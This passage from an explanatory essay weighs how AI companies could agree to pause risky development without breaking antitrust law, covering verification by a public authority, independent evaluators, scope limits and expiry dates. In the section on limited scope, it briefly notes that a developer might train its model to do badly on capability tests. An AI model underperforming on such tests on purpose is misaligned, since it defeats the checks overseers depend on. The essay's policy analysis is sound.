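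Publicity also puts companies that try to follow the law at a disadvantage unless the law protects them. Executives may respond to the September lawsuit by saying less in public, which would make the next agreement harder to judge. A legal exemption could reverse this incentive by covering only terms the companies had published.

### An authority as verifier

Companies could report to a public authority instead of to one another. The authority would tell each company only whether the others had complied, so companies would learn little that could help them coordinate prices or product launches. It could also refuse to enforce terms that went beyond safety.

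But the authority would need experts who could recognise a forbidden project, and many of them work for the companies. The authority might come to depend on the companies or protect them from new competitors. It could also serve a government that wanted AI to advance faster, or one that wanted the companies' secrets for its own military. One member of the Chamber of Commerce's panel favoured guidance from the antitrust agencies but wished for more confidence in how the agencies would perform.

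Independent evaluators could avoid some of these political problems, because they could check a company's safety promises without any agreement between competitors. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with evaluators inside the company. If evaluators also enforced an unlawful joint pause in Europe, however, the European Commission could fine them, as it fined the consultancy AC-Treuhand for helping cartels.

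### A limited scope

A pause agreement could cover only models that failed specified safety tests, and ban the companies from discussing prices, customers or staff pay. These limits would reduce the harm to customers and give the companies less opportunity to collude on other matters. They could also keep competing with models that had passed.

But a narrow limit is easier to evade. Suppose companies agree not to increase the computing power they use to train a model, but their algorithms become three times as efficient each year. After two years, the same computing power would accomplish what took nine times as much at the start.

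A limit on capabilities would target the danger more directly but be harder to check. Companies could disagree about which tests were relevant, and a developer might train its model to do badly on them. Broader rules would close some of these gaps but would also restrict more harmless products.

### Expiry dates

Felstead suggests that Congress could permit limits on output that are demonstrably linked to a specific risk, temporary, and open to review. An expiry date would stop companies from using an old danger to justify a permanent restriction. They would have to show regularly that the danger still existed and that the pause was reducing it.

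A fixed end date creates the same weakness as in the two-firm example. In the last month, neither firm fears future punishment, so both cheat. Since they expect this, they have no reason to be honest in the month before either, and the same reasoning can undo the agreement month by month back to the start. An AI company might also spend the pause buying chips and preparing a huge training run for the day it ends.

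Uncertain renewal does less damage. If an authority has a 5% chance of ending the agreement each month, a company with a monthly δ of 0.99 behaves as if its δ were about 0.94. That is still far above the 0.5 that the two firms need when cheating is always detected. But the authority would have to be willing to end a pause that established companies found profitable, and to renew one that had become unpopular because nothing had gone wrong.
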